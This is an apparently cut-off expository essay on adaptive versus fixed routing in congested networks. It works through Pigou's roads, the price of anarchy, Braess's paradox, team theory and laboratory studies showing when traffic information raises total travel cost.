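# When more information makes coordination worse: adaptive and fixed routing in multi-agent systems

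## Routing, congestion and the claim to be tested

Routing is the choice of a path through a network. Commuters choose among roads, internet routers choose the links that carry each packet of data, and warehouse robots choose among aisles. The word "agent" covers all of these travellers and the programs that pick paths for them. Routing is hard because agents delay each other. The congestion cost of a road or link is the delay on it, which rises with the number of agents using it. The delay may rise steeply, as on a narrow bridge, or hardly at all, as on a wide road with room to spare.

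If a single controller could set every path, routing would be a calculation problem. Roughgarden and Tardos (2001), in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?*, start from the observation that such central control is often difficult or impossible, which leaves network users free to follow their own interests. Under this decentralised choice, each agent picks its own path, and the traffic pattern is the combined result of these choices.

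Agents also differ in what information they use to choose a route. In non-adaptive routing, which computer scientists call oblivious routing, the choice does not depend on current traffic. *Electrical Flows for Polylogarithmic Competitive Oblivious Routing* (2023) describes the usual method, in which an engineer computes a routing table in advance and each packet draws its path at random using the table's probabilities. Non-adaptive agents therefore need not all take the same path, and the table can be based on very good knowledge of the map. *(l,k)-Routing on Plane Grids* (2008) describes adaptive routing as routing in which the path may depend on other packets or on events in the network during the journey. Adaptive schemes might need central control or frequent changes of route, according to *Compact Oblivious Routing in Weighted Graphs* (2020), and oblivious schemes are usually much easier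 to build.

### User equilibrium and system optimum

In *Some Theoretical Aspects of Road Traffic Research* (1952), Wardrop examined how traffic divides between alternative routes, a question road planners had mostly settled by rough assumption. Assigning every vehicle to the quickest route does not answer it, because the vehicles change the speeds that made that route quickest. Wardrop proposed two criteria. Under one, all the routes in use take the same time, and a single vehicle would take longer on any unused route. Under the other, "the average journey time is a minimum".

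The equal-times pattern is now called the user equilibrium, in which no agent can cut its own cost if it alone switches routes. The minimum-average pattern is the system optimum, which has the lowest total cost over all agents. Wardrop thought the optimum was more efficient but the equilibrium more likely in practice, because drivers keep switching routes until switching no longer saves them time. Correa, Schulz and Stier-Moses (2004), in *Selfish Routing in Capacitated Networks*, also expect real city traffic to be closer to the user equilibrium. In Wardrop's made-up example with three routes, the optimum's gain over the equilibrium was not very large.

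### Pigou's two roads

The standard illustration of the gap goes back to the Cambridge economist Arthur Pigou, who in 1920 described, without numbers, two roads between the same origin and destination. Left alone, carts would spread out until both roads were equally troublesome, although moving a few carts could greatly ease one road while hardly burdening the other. *Pigou, Knight, Diminishing Returns, and Optimal Pigouvian Congestion Tolls* (McDonald, 2013) shows that Pigou meant this as an example of a competitive industry with rising costs rather than as a lesson about traffic. He dropped it from later editions after the economist Frank Knight showed that it did not support his point. Transport economists revived it in the 1950s to illustrate the gap.

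The usual modern version has 1,000 drivers. The wide road always takes 1 minute. The narrow road takes x/1000 minutes when x drivers use it. The narrow road never takes more than a minute, so nobody gains by leaving it, and at equilibrium all 1,000 drivers use it. Each takes 1 minute, for a total of 1,000 driver-minutes.

A planner could reduce total travel time. With x drivers on the narrow road, the total is x²/1000 + (1000 − x) driver-minutes, which is lowest at x = 500. Half the drivers then take half a minute and the other half take a full minute, for a total of 750 driver-minutes. Nobody is worse off than at the equilibrium, but drivers would not keep to this split on their own, because each driver on the wide road could save almost half a minute by switching.

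The reason is an externality, a harm that an agent's choice imposes on others and that the agent does not count. One more driver on the narrow road slows each of the x drivers already there by a thousandth of a minute. This adds x/1000 minutes in total, the same as the newcomer's own journey time. At x = 500 the two add up to one minute, the time the wide road takes, so a driver who counted both would be indifferent between the roads. Roughgarden and Tardos give the general form. If the delay at traffic x is c(x), one more unit of traffic adds c(x) + x·c′(x) to the total delay, and self-interested agents ignore the second term. A toll can make them take it into account. A charge worth half a minute on the narrow road would leave 500 drivers there. As McDonald recounts, Knight had already seen that a private owner of the congested road would set an efficient price.

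### The price of anarchy

Dividing the equilibrium total by the optimal total gives 1000/750, or 4/3. This ratio is the price of anarchy, defined as total travel time at the worst equilibrium divided by total travel time at the system optimum. The word "worst" matters when there are several equilibria, as there are here. Having 999 drivers on the narrow road and one on the wide road is also an equilibrium, because the driver on the wide road would still take one minute after switching. The total is then slightly lower, at 999.001 minutes.

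Roughgarden and Tardos proved that 4/3 is the worst possible ratio in any network with linear delays, meaning delays of the form ax + b with a and b nonnegative. Their proof builds the optimum in two stages, starting from an equilibrium with total delay C. The first stage halves the traffic on every road. With linear delays, this pattern is the system optimum for half as much traffic, and its total delay is at least C/4. The second stage adds the other half of the traffic. Each unit adds at least the marginal total delay at the halved pattern, which on a road with equilibrium traffic x is 2a(x/2) + b = ax + b, the delay at the full equilibrium. The second half therefore adds at least C/2, so no pattern for the full traffic can have a total delay below 3C/4. In Pigou's example both bounds hold with equality, since the first 500 drivers spend 250 driver-minutes and the next 500 add a minute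 each.

Correa and colleagues call the bound a welcome surprise, but it holds only under certain conditions. One is that travel times are linear in traffic. If the narrow road instead takes (x/1000)¹⁰ minutes, it takes almost no time until it is nearly full. The total travel time at equilibrium is still 1,000 minutes, while a planner who moved about 213 drivers to the wide road would reduce it to about 285, a ratio of 3.5. Higher powers raise the ratio without limit. Roughgarden and Tardos also proved a weaker guarantee for every continuous travel time that rises with traffic: the total at equilibrium is never more than the total under the best routing of twice as much traffic. Another condition is that each agent makes up a negligible share of the traffic. With a small number of agents, each taking one whole path, the worst ratio for linear travel times is 2.5.

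The worst-case ratio is also a poor forecast, because the actual ratio depends on demand. Cominetti, Dose and Scarsini (2019) examine this dependence in detail in *The Price of Anarchy in Routing Games as a Function of the Demand*. They prove that, with linear costs, the ratio can peak only at levels of demand where the set of routes in use changes. On Pigou's roads, the ratio is 1 with 500 drivers or fewer, when everybody should take the narrow road. It rises to 4/3 at 1,000 drivers, the point at which drivers start to use the wide road, and falls to about 1.14 at 2,000.

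### Braess's paradox

Pigou's example uses a fixed set of roads, but in 1968 the German mathematician Dietrich Braess showed that adding a road can make everybody's journey longer. *On a Paradox of Traffic Planning* (Braess, Nagurney and Wakolbinger, 2005) is the English version of his paper. Its network has two routes from start to finish, each made of one road that congests quickly and one that is slow but congests little. A new link between the routes' midpoints lets drivers take both of the roads that congest quickly. With six units of traffic, each journey takes 83 time units without the link and 92 with it.

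The effect occurs only at intermediate levels of traffic. With two units, the link cuts the journey time from 61 to 52, so a planner who tested it in light traffic would conclude that it worked. With twenty units, no drivers use the link at equilibrium.

Later experiments use a version with 18 drivers. In *Choice of routes in congested traffic networks* (Rapoport, Kugler and colleagues, 2009), the drivers were paid volunteers. In *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior in Dynamic Routing Games* (Goodyear, Guo and Johari, 2025), they were agents built on a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. Each of the two routes has one leg that costs each driver 10 times the number of drivers on it and another that costs a flat 210, so a route with n drivers costs each of them 10n + 210. At equilibrium, nine drivers take each route, at a cost of 300 each.

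Now a bridge opens between the midpoints. Crossing it adds nothing to a trip's total, and it lets a driver replace the flat leg with the other route's congestible leg. Even with all 18 drivers on it, that leg adds only 180, against 210 for the flat leg, so crossing is better whatever the others do. The first driver to cross has a total of 190 instead of 300. But all 18 have the same reason to cross, and once they do, both congestible legs carry 18 drivers and everyone's total is 180 + 180 = 360. Returning to an old route would raise a driver's total to 390, so nobody switches back.

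If a planner could send just two drivers across the bridge, the total would fall slightly below what it was before the bridge existed.

| Traffic pattern | Total cost | Worst-off driver | Best-off driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bridge, 9/9 split (equilibrium and optimum) | 5,400 | 300 | 300 |
| Bridge, all 18 cross it (equilibrium) | 6,480 | 360 | 360 |
| Bridge, two cross it (a system optimum) | 5,360 | 310 | 200 |

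The price of anarchy is 6,480/5,360, or about 1.21, with the bridge open, and 1 without the bridge, where the equilibrium is also the optimum.

### Options, information, freedom and communication

Braess's paradox is about having more options, and it doesn't directly show that having more information can hurt. Braess assumed that every driver has the information needed to choose a route, both before and after the new link opens. Only the set of roads changes. Discussions of the paradox often confuse more options with three other things: more information about conditions, more freedom to adapt, and more communication between agents.

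Information here means knowledge of the network as it stands, such as which roads exist, how delay rises with traffic, or how crowded a road is now. In *Braess' paradox in the age of traffic information*, Bittihn and Schadschneider (2020) simulated drivers who chose routes from their own past experience and drivers who used traffic data like that in a navigation app. Braess' paradox could still occur in both cases, which is evidence that information fails to remove the harm a new road causes, but not that information causes harm itself.

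Telling drivers about a road can have the same effect as building it, because drivers can't choose a road they have never heard of. If the bridge had been there for years and none of the 18 drivers knew of it, they would split 9/9, and each would have a travel time of 300. If all of them were then told about it, each driver's travel time would end up at 360, even though no road had changed. In *Informational Braess' Paradox*, Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2016) modelled agents who can use only the roads they know, and showed that when all agents have the same knowledge, this version of the paradox is identical to Braess's.

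Freedom to adapt is the ability to act on what one learns. A driver on a motorway without exits cannot act on a traffic report, however accurate it is. Researchers call the ability to change route during the journey, after learning the state of the road ahead, recourse. Experiments can easily change information and freedom together. In *Route vs. Segment*, a laboratory study, players in one condition committed to a whole route at the origin, while players in the other chose at every junction after receiving congestion reports on the way. The second group had both more information and more freedom, so a difference between the conditions would not by itself show which one caused it.

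Communication is the exchange of messages between agents, such as observations, plans and promises. Drivers can get information without communicating, for example from a roadside sensor. Even if the 18 drivers knew everything about the network, they could still benefit from communicating, since an agreement to avoid the bridge would save each of them 60. Communication may not be enough, however, because a driver who breaks the agreement while the others keep it lowers their own total from 300 to 190.

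### The claim

The claim to be tested is that giving agents more information can raise total cost once they have changed their behaviour in response, even though the physical system is unchanged.

"Physical system unchanged" excludes building a new road, as in Braess's example, but allows an announcement about an existing one. "Once their behaviour has responded" matters because the first agent to learn something usually gains. If only one driver discovers the bridge, that driver saves 110 and the total also falls, by 20. The loss comes when the other drivers start using the bridge too. The word "can" makes this a claim about possibility, so a single sound example would establish it without showing how common the harm is.

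Suppose the 1,000 drivers in Pigou's example do not know which of the two roads is the narrow one, and each tosses a coin. About half end up on each road, and the total travel time is about 750 driver-minutes, practically the optimum. Telling them all which road is which raises the total to 1,000 at the new equilibrium. With only 400 drivers, the same announcement cuts the total from about 240 to 160, because the total is lowest when all 400 take the narrow road. With these numbers, the announcement raises the total when there are between roughly 670 and 2,000 drivers and lowers it outside that range.

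In that example the information is accurate and every driver uses it correctly. The harm comes from a conflict of interest, because each driver ignores the delay they cause others. If all the drivers cared about the total delay, the announcement would do no harm. Timing can also cause harm, and the 18-driver network without the bridge isolates this cause because its equilibrium is also the optimum. Suppose 10 drivers took one route yesterday and 8 took the other, and this morning all 18 read those figures and choose the route that was emptier. Each driver's delay is 390, compared with 300 under an even split. The figures were true when measured but false by the time the drivers acted on them, which makes them stale information. The drivers are also herding, which means that many agents rush to one option because they saw the same signal. A team with a common goal could herd just as easily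 if its members all applied the same rule to the same report.

### Yardsticks and baselines

Total cost is the main measure, but other measures can lead to different conclusions about the same traffic. Braess used the slowest driver's time, noted that the average could be used instead, and left the choice to traffic planners because mathematics could not settle it. The choice matters in the 18-driver network, where sending two drivers over the bridge lowers the total cost from 5,400 to 5,360 but raises the highest individual cost from 300 to 310. Acemoglu and colleagues use a narrower measure, the cost to the users who received the new information, so information can be harmful by their definition without raising the total cost.

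Average route loads can hide variation from day to day. If all 18 drivers take the same route and switch together every day, each route still averages nine drivers a day, as at the equilibrium, but every driver pays 390 every day. Goodyear and colleagues therefore also count how often each agent switches route from one round to the next.

Measuring harm from information also requires a baseline. The claim should be tested by comparing agents who have more information with agents who have less, on the same roads and with the same demand, after both groups' route choices have settled. The price of anarchy compares free choice with a planner's optimum, and Braess's paradox compares a network with and without a road, so neither varies what agents know. A high price of anarchy shows room for improvement, but giving agents more information may raise or lower total travel time.

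The most common view is that more information helps, because agents who know the conditions can avoid slow roads and spread out over the network. Theorists who stress conflicting interests argue that information does harm when it draws self-interested agents onto roads where they delay one another. Others attribute the harm to many agents reacting at the same time to old data, whatever their interests. Researchers on oblivious routing argue that well-designed fixed or random routes come close enough to the best possible result that agents can often do without current data. Researchers on information design study what to tell which agents so that their own choices give a better total result, and they hold that agents should receive only selected information.

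## The view that more information helps

### A lone driver can ignore a report

The case for information is easiest to see with one driver and no other traffic. Suppose one of two roads takes 10 minutes and the other takes 20, and the driver doesn't know which is which. Either choice takes 15 minutes on average. A traffic report that names the faster road correctly 80% of the time cuts the average to 12 minutes for a driver who follows it, and a perfect report cuts it to 10. A driver who ignores either report still averages 15. *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games and a Partial Converse* (Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel, 2020) gives this as the reason more information cannot hurt a single decision-maker, who "can always choose to ignore this information".

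The guarantee applies to the best expected result, not to every journey. A driver who follows the 80% accurate report still takes the slow road one day in five.

In *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), the statistician David Blackwell turned this idea into a general way of comparing sources of information. He called one source more informative than another if, in every decision problem, a person using it can attain any expected losses that are attainable with the other. The perfect traffic report is more informative than the 80% report because a driver with the perfect report can imitate the weaker one by reversing it at random one day in five. Adding noise to a signal in this way is called garbling. By Blackwell's theorem, for problems with finitely many possibilities, one source is at least as good as another for every lone decision-maker exactly when the second is a garbling of the first.

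Many pairs of information sources can't be ranked by how informative they are. Some drivers will find news of accidents on one road more useful, while others will prefer news of roadworks on another. But a driver can always ignore a free report, so adding it to what they already know never leaves them less informed.

### Teams with one payoff

In *Economic Theory of Teams*, the economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner extended the question to groups. They asked how best to provide information and divide it among decision-makers who share interests and beliefs. Members of such a team may know different things, but they all want to minimize the same total, and they agree in advance how each will act on what he or she learns.

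Let θ be the state of the roads, yᵢ what agent i knows, and γᵢ the rule that turns this knowledge into a route. If C is the total cost, the team's lowest achievable expected cost is the minimum of E[C(θ, γ₁(y₁), …, γₙ(yₙ))] over all combinations of rules. Giving any agent an extra signal adds possible rules and removes none, since the agent can ignore the signal, so this minimum cannot rise.

The announcement that harmed 1,000 self-interested drivers on Pigou's roads need not harm a team of 1,000 drivers, because the team could ignore it and keep choosing roads by coin toss.

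Communication within a team works in much the same way. Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, proved that when sending messages carries no penalty, a team can do no better than have every member report everything it observes. They start with any other arrangement, including one in which members keep quiet or lie, that gives the team an expected reward of K. Under full reporting, each agent knows what all the others have seen, so it can work out which messages they would have sent under that arrangement and act as it would have acted on them. The team can therefore expect a reward of at least K.

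Full reporting also makes planning easier. Finding the best joint plan without communication is in general NEXP-complete, so it can take time exponential in the size of the problem. Pynadath and Tambe showed that with free communication, the problem is no harder than planning for a single agent who sees everything the team sees.

### Four premises

The team argument has four premises, and each of the later views denies at least one.

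This view assumes that the agents have a common goal. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel describe a card game in which the players' goals differ and information hurts them both. One player guesses whether a hidden card is red or black, and the other hears that guess before making their own. If the guesses match, each player gets $2. If they differ, whoever is right gets $6 and the other gets nothing. When neither has seen the card, the second player does best to contradict the first, and each wins $3 on average. When both have seen it, both name the true colour and get $2. Neither gains by ignoring what they saw, because the other would still name the true colour and might take the whole $6. Two players who pooled their winnings would always give different answers and collect $6 between them, whether or not they had seen the card.

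Theorists who stress conflicting interests deny this premise, as do researchers on information design, who choose what to tell agents because they cannot set the agents' goals. But the premise can be loosened a little. Bassan, Gossner and colleagues (1999) proved in *A Class of Games with Positive Value of Information* that information also helps in games where, once the players have it, a single outcome is best for all of them. Neyman (1991) argued in *The positive value of information* that a player who alone receives better information cannot be worse off at equilibrium, if the analyst compares the situations with and without that information as parts of one larger game.

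The agents must also choose their rules jointly. A rule that suits one driver can work badly when everyone follows it. In the earlier example, all 18 drivers switched to the route that had been emptier the day before. They needed a plan under which one driver switched and the rest stayed. Agents often have no such plan, according to the view that blames simultaneous reactions to old data.

The view that more information helps depends on messages taking no effort to send and arriving on time. Pynadath and Tambe assume that every message arrives instantly and without error. When they added a penalty for sending messages, they found that STEAM, an existing system for coordinating teams of agents, communicated more than was worthwhile in a significant range of settings. Researchers on oblivious routing doubt that current data can ever be had without effort, since somebody has to measure traffic,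 send the figures and keep changing routes. Researchers who blame old data for poor coordination deny that the information agents receive is timely.

Finally, the agents must use what they learn correctly. They need to know how reliable a report is and how much to change their behaviour in response. An agent that treats an old figure as current breaks this premise, even if its intentions are good.

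### Twelve vehicles on two changing roads

These premises are sufficient for information to help, but not all of them are necessary. It can help agents who care only about themselves.

Twelve vehicles share two roads. Each day one road costs n per vehicle when n vehicles use it, and the other costs 2n. Each road is equally likely to be the lower-cost one. Drivers who do not know which is which expect a cost of 1.5n on both, so they split evenly, six on each road. The cost is then 6 for each vehicle on the lower-cost road and 12 for each vehicle on the other, for a total of 108.

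Now all twelve drivers learn each morning which road is the low-cost one. At equilibrium, eight take that road and four take the high-cost one. Each driver's cost is 8, and the total falls to 96. No driver gains by switching, because moving to the high-cost road would raise their cost to 10 and moving to the low-cost road would raise it to 9. A planner could not improve on this either, since splits of 7/5 and 9/3 both raise the total to 99.

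Selfish routing does no harm here because each road's cost per vehicle is proportional to its traffic. When a road's cost per vehicle is *an*, one more vehicle adds about 2*an* to the total, and its driver bears *an* of that. Drivers therefore ignore half of the cost they add on either road, and the road with the lower cost to them is also the one where they add less to the total. On Pigou's roads, by contrast, drivers ignore a cost only on the narrow road, which distorts the comparison.

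Even in this favourable case, the gain depends on how drivers use the report. If all twelve take the road it names, the total is 144, well above the total with no report. Suppose instead that the report is right three days in four. If the drivers know this and discount the report accordingly, seven will take the road it names, and the total will average 105. If they trust it completely, eight will take that road, and the total will average 108, the same as with no report.

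| What the drivers have | Vehicles on the road named as cheap | Average total cost |
|---|---|---|
| No report (six on each road) | – | 108 |
| Correct report, equilibrium response | 8 | 96 |
| Report right 75% of the time, discounted | 7 | 105 |
| Report right 75% of the time, fully trusted | 8 | 108 |
| Yesterday's report, fully trusted | 8 | 120 |
| Correct report, everybody follows it | 12 | 144 |

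Drivers who discount a report properly gain from any report that is right more than half the time, and their gain grows with its accuracy. If the report's accuracy is p, they send 4(1 + p) vehicles to the named road, and the total is 48(2 − p)(1 + p) if we allow fractional vehicles. The total falls steadily from 108 at p = 0.5 to 96 at p = 1.

### Routers that learn

Computer networks come closer than commuters to the conditions of team theory, because one operator can program all the routers to pursue the same goal. Warehouse robots that gain from live guidance are in a similar position. In work on packet routing in the mid-1990s, Choi and Yeung described routers as having to cooperate towards a common, global objective even though they can exchange messages only with their neighbours.

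Q-routing was an early success. In *Packet Routing in Dynamically Changing Networks*, Boyan and Littman (1993) gave each router a small learning program that estimates how long a packet will take to reach its destination through each neighbour. Suppose a router's estimate through one neighbour is 20 milliseconds. It sends a packet that way, which takes 6 milliseconds to wait and cross the link, and the neighbour sends back its own estimate of 24 milliseconds for the rest of the trip. The total is 30, so the router raises its estimate part of the way towards 30. Over many packets, these small corrections spread information about congestion backwards through the network, although no router ever has a view of the whole network.

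On a simulated, irregular network of 36 nodes, Q-routing outperformed a non-adaptive method that used precomputed shortest paths, and it kept routing efficiently when the load varied. The comparison shows that routing by learned delays can outperform one kind of fixed routing. Precomputed shortest paths are a weak baseline under heavy load, because packets keep going down the same links however long the queues grow. Boyan and Littman also recognised a tradeoff between discovering shortcuts and keeping routes stable.

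Wolpert, Kirshner and colleagues (1999), in *Adaptivity in Agent-Based Routing for Data Networks*, reported larger gains over a different baseline, the standard routing algorithm Bellman-Ford. In Bellman-Ford, which is itself adaptive, each router keeps an estimate of the shortest path to a destination and sends all its traffic for that destination along the first link of that path. Wolpert and colleagues argued that these estimates are always somewhat out of date, and that putting all the traffic on one link is inefficient even with perfect estimates. They had routers split traffic between links instead and learn the proportions from the throughput of the whole system, which gave the routers a common goal.

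Wolpert and colleagues ran 40 trials on a small simulated network with two sources and two destinations. Total delay was 1,537,914 under Bellman-Ford and about 520,000 when the source routers learned independently. It fell to about 500,000 when these routers also factored in each other's chosen proportions. They describe the overall gain as a threefold improvement in throughput.

Most of that improvement cannot be credited to extra information, because the learners also had a better way of dividing traffic. Comparing the two kinds of learner isolates the effect of information better, and there, knowing the other router's choices cut delay by about 4%. The lowest delay, 444,637, came from fixed proportions that the experimenters had found by exhaustive search. With steady traffic, then, the learners approached the performance of a good fixed setting but did not beat it.

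Fresher information also helped in a simulated telephone network. In *Cooperative Information Sharing to Improve Distributed Learning in Multi-Agent Systems* (Dutta, Jennings and Moreau, 2005), the agents that handled a call told one another their available bandwidth after the task was complete. These agents connected up to 60% more calls than agents using other methods, including Q-routing, and in some settings sent only a quarter as many messages. Dutta and colleagues also tried letting every agent broadcast every change in its state, but the simulation ran out of memory even on the smallest network with the lightest load.

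### Drivers who learn of an incident

Experiments with people test the harder case, in which nobody has programmed the travellers to share a goal. *The Effect of Real-Time Information on Travelers’ Route Choice Behaviors* (Lu, Gao and colleagues, 2014) reports eight sessions in which 16 students chose routes home from work on 120 simulated days. Their choices determined one another's travel times. They could take a safe road or a branch that led to a second junction, where they chose between a highway and a slower detour.

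An incident blocked part of the highway on one day in four. The highway took 20 + 0.5x minutes on a normal day and 20 + 27.5x on an incident day, where x is the number of drivers on it. In half the sessions, a sign just before the second junction showed whether there was an incident. Matching sessions with and without the sign had the same pattern of incidents, so the sign was the main difference between them.

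The average trip took 59.78 minutes without the sign and 42.13 with it. Trip times also varied much less, with the standard deviation falling from 41.40 minutes to 18.53. About 90% of the students with access to the sign followed the obvious rule of taking the highway on normal days and the detour on incident days.

At equilibrium, the averages would have been 51.5 minutes without the sign and 41.5 with it. So theory predicts about 10 of the nearly 18 minutes saved, if drivers are self-interested and know the odds. The sign saved the rest by making up for bad judgement about risk, because students without it did worse than the equilibrium. About seven of them took the highway on a typical day, compared with four at equilibrium. On an incident day, seven drivers would each spend 212.5 minutes just on the highway.

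The incident makes this a favourable test. It creates a large difference in travel time that no driver caused, and drivers who avoid it also reduce the delay for others who would have been stuck with them. Information about what other drivers have been doing may work differently, and a smaller, earlier experiment provides slight evidence of this. In *Information impacts on route choice and learning behavior in a congested network*, Lu, Gao and Ben-Elia (2011) put twelve people into two groups of six on a different network. Each group made 60 trips without news of incidents and then 60 with it. After every trip, one group also learned the travel times on the routes its members had not taken.

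| Average travel time (minutes) | Without incident news | With incident news |
|---|---|---|
| Own route's time only | 105.3 | 92.7 |
| Times on all routes | 116.0 | 96.8 |

Incident news cut travel times in both groups, but each group received it second, so practice may explain part of the gain. People who were told the times on all routes had longer journeys. Lu and colleagues suggest that this feedback drew people towards the riskier road. However, each group had only six people, so the difference could easily reflect who happened to be in which group. The paper on the larger experiment describes the pilot's results as not statistically significant. The larger experiment left out this feedback, so it cannot show whether the effect was real.

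## The view that information harms when agents have conflicting interests

The sign in the larger experiment by Lu and colleagues kept drivers away from a blocked highway. Information can also draw drivers towards a road, and the outcome then depends on whom they delay there. Suppose a report shows one driver a faster route. The driver takes it without considering the delay to everybody who already uses part of it, and other drivers follow until the route no longer saves anybody time. By then all of them may have longer trips than before the report, and none can shorten their own trip by switching back alone.

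Arnott, de Palma and Lindsey (1991), in *Does providing information to drivers reduce traffic congestion?*, questioned the presumption that route guidance must reduce congestion. In their model of the morning rush hour, commuters choose a departure time and one of two routes, whose capacities vary unpredictably. Telling every driver the exact capacities lowers the expected cost, but imperfect information may not, because it can lead drivers to change their departure times in ways that worsen congestion. Han, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *The value of pre-trip information on departure time and route choice*, still considered it unclear whether information always lowers the cost of the morning commute, particularly when it is not fully accurate.

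Later theorists found networks in which even perfectly accurate information does harm, so inaccurate reports cannot explain every case.

### Equilibrium with recourse

*User Equilibrium with Recourse* (Unnikrishnan and Waller, 2009) extends Wardrop's equilibrium to drivers who plan how to use information they will receive on the way. Each driver chooses a routing policy, a rule that picks the next road for every report the driver might receive at a junction, such as "take the bridge if it is clear, otherwise stay on this road." Drivers know how delay rises with traffic and how often each road is disrupted, but they learn a road's condition that day only when they reach the junction where it begins. At equilibrium, all the policies in use have the same expected travel time, and no driver can shorten their own by switching policies.

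In this model, drivers with recourse generally have shorter journeys than drivers who must commit to a route. But Unnikrishnan and Waller also found a network where the information makes everyone's journey longer. Wijayaratna, Dixit and colleagues (2017) named this effect in *An experimental study of the Online Information Paradox* and built a similar network for the laboratory.

### The Online Information Paradox

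Twelve drivers travel from A to D through a network shaped like Braess's. They can go through B or through C, and a one-way link lets drivers at C cross to B. Links A-C and B-D each take as many units of time as there are drivers on them. Links A-B and C-D always take 10 units. The crossing from C to B takes 1 unit on a normal day and 20 when there is an incident, which happens on one day in five.

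Without news, a driver judges the crossing by its average travel time, which is 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 1 = 4.8. Six drivers take A-B-D and six take A-C-D, with a travel time of 16 each. The route over the crossing would take 6 + 4.8 + 6 = 16.8 even before counting the delay an extra driver adds, so nobody uses it. The total travel time is 192.

Now a sign at C shows whether there is an incident. On a normal day, a driver at C who crosses has a cost of 1 instead of 10 on the next link, then joins six drivers on B-D, for a journey cost of 6 + 1 + 7 = 14. Crossing lowers that driver's cost by 2 but raises the cost for each of the six others on B-D by 1, so the total rises by 4.

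More drivers at C cross until B-D is so busy that crossing saves no time. The extra traffic slows the drivers who started towards B, so some of them start towards C instead, where they can use the sign. The table splits this adjustment into stages for illustration, and its last row shows the equilibrium.

| Drivers starting towards C | Of these, crossing on normal days | Expected cost via C | Expected cost via A-B-D | Expected total |
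|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (no sign) | 0 | 16 | 16 | 192 |
| 6 | 3 | 16 | 18.4 | 206.4 |
| 7 | 4 | 17 | 18.2 | 210 |
| 8 | 5 | 18 | 18 | 216 |

Every driver's expected cost has risen from 16 to 18. The total is 220 on normal days and 200 on incident days, so the drivers do worse with the sign even on days when it warns of an incident. On those days eight drivers crowd onto A-C because they chose it hoping for a clear crossing. Lu and colleagues saw a related response in their pilot experiment, where information available further along the route encouraged people to plan for it at the origin.

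A planner who saw the same sign would never send anybody over the crossing. If *k* drivers cross on a normal day and the planner routes the other drivers as well as possible, the total is 192 + 3*k* + *k*²/2, allowing fractional drivers. This is lowest at *k* = 0. Each crossing saves 9 units by replacing a link that adds 10 to the total with one that adds 1, but it also puts an extra vehicle on a link that congests, which adds at least 12. The crossing is even worse on incident days. The planner's best total is therefore 192 with or without the sign, and the whole loss of 24 comes from drivers using the news selfishly.

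Tolls confirm this diagnosis. An extra driver on A-C or B-D, when each carries six, delays the others there by 6 units in all. With a toll of 6 on each of these links, both original routes cost 22 including the toll, while the route over the crossing costs at least 25 on a normal day. Nobody crosses, and the sign does no harm. (The tolls move money around without adding to the total delay.)

*Marginal Cost Pricing for System Optimal Traffic Assignment with Recourse* (Rambha, Boyles and colleagues, 2018) derives such tolls for general networks. The tolls vary with each road's condition and make the equilibrium with recourse match the best plan for drivers who have the same news. In the paper's small example, one unit of traffic can take a detour that always takes 1 unit of time or a direct road that takes *x*² in normal conditions and 2*x* during an incident, where *x* is the amount of traffic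 that uses the road in that condition. Incidents are short, so 60% of drivers find the direct road normal and 40% find it disrupted. At equilibrium everyone takes the direct road whatever its condition, and the expected total travel time is 0.536. Tolls of 0.667 in normal conditions and 0.5 during incidents reduce it to 0.490.

The harm in the twelve-driver network depends on when the news arrives and how often incidents happen. If the sign stood at A, so that drivers knew the state of the crossing before choosing any road, the expected total would be 220.8. Earlier news is worse here because drivers on both sides can respond to it fully. If incidents never happened, everybody would know that the crossing added 1 unit to a trip, and the total would be 228 with or without a sign. Uncertainty protects the drivers completely only when it keeps them all off the crossing, which requires incidents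 on at least 3 days in 19 (about 16%). The loss from a sign at C peaks at about 26 units at that frequency and falls to 12 when incidents happen every other day.

### The laboratory test

Wijayaratna and colleagues recruited 144 students and staff at the University of New South Wales and divided them into 12 groups of 12. Each group played 20 rounds with the sign and 20 without it, and half the groups had the sign first. An incident occurred in four rounds of each set. Players started each round with 45 units, and their travel cost was subtracted from this. One randomly chosen round from each set counted towards their pay. After every round, each player saw the traffic conditions that all the players had experienced.

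The average total cost was 210.6 without the sign and 219.2 with it. The cost rose in 11 of the 12 groups, and Wijayaratna and colleagues report that the increase was statistically significant. With the sign, the average number of drivers on each route matched the predicted equilibrium to the nearest whole driver, on both normal and incident days.

The increase of 8.5 units was much smaller than the predicted 24, mainly because people without the sign did worse than they would have in equilibrium. Nearly two drivers per round took the crossing anyway, presumably hoping it would be clear. The next table shows the average number who crossed and the total cost calculated from the average traffic on each route.

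| Type of round | Crossing, no sign | Crossing, sign | Total, no sign | Total, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.7 | 4.8 | 198 | 219 |
| Incident | 2.2 | 0.1 | 243 | 201 |

The sign did save people from driving into incidents, as it did in the experiments by Lu and colleagues. It also made the total cost more predictable, reducing the standard deviation between rounds from 24.9 to 15.5. But incidents happened in only one round in five, and in the other four the sign drew people onto the crossing.

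In the last three rounds, the average total was 194.8 without the sign and 219.3 with it, close to the predicted gap. People without the sign had learned with practice to stay off the crossing. This suggests the harm would not have disappeared with a few more rounds. However, *Congestion Information and Efficiency*, another laboratory study, found that telling everybody about congestion did harm only in the short run.

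The experiment varied how players chose as well as what they knew. Players without the sign chose their whole route at A, while players with it chose one link at a time. In theory, choosing in stages gives no advantage without new information, because a driver who learns nothing on the way can choose just as well at the start. But people may still choose differently when they decide in stages, and a third condition with staged choices but no sign would have tested that.

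### Learning that a road exists

Information can also mean knowing about more roads. In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, there are several types of driver, and each type knows a particular set of roads. At an information-constrained equilibrium, every driver takes the fastest route using only roads they know. Drivers of different types can therefore have different travel times for the same trip. An Informational Braess' Paradox occurs when one type learns of more roads, nobody else learns anything, and the newly informed drivers end up with longer travel times.

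Whether this can happen depends on the shape of the network. Acemoglu and colleagues call a network linearly independent if every route has at least one link that no other route uses. The simplest case is several separate roads from start to finish. If a network consists of linearly independent pieces joined end to end, newly informed drivers are never worse off, whatever the delays, the demand and the knowledge of other drivers. In every other network with a single origin and destination, some combination of delays, demand and driver knowledge produces the paradox.

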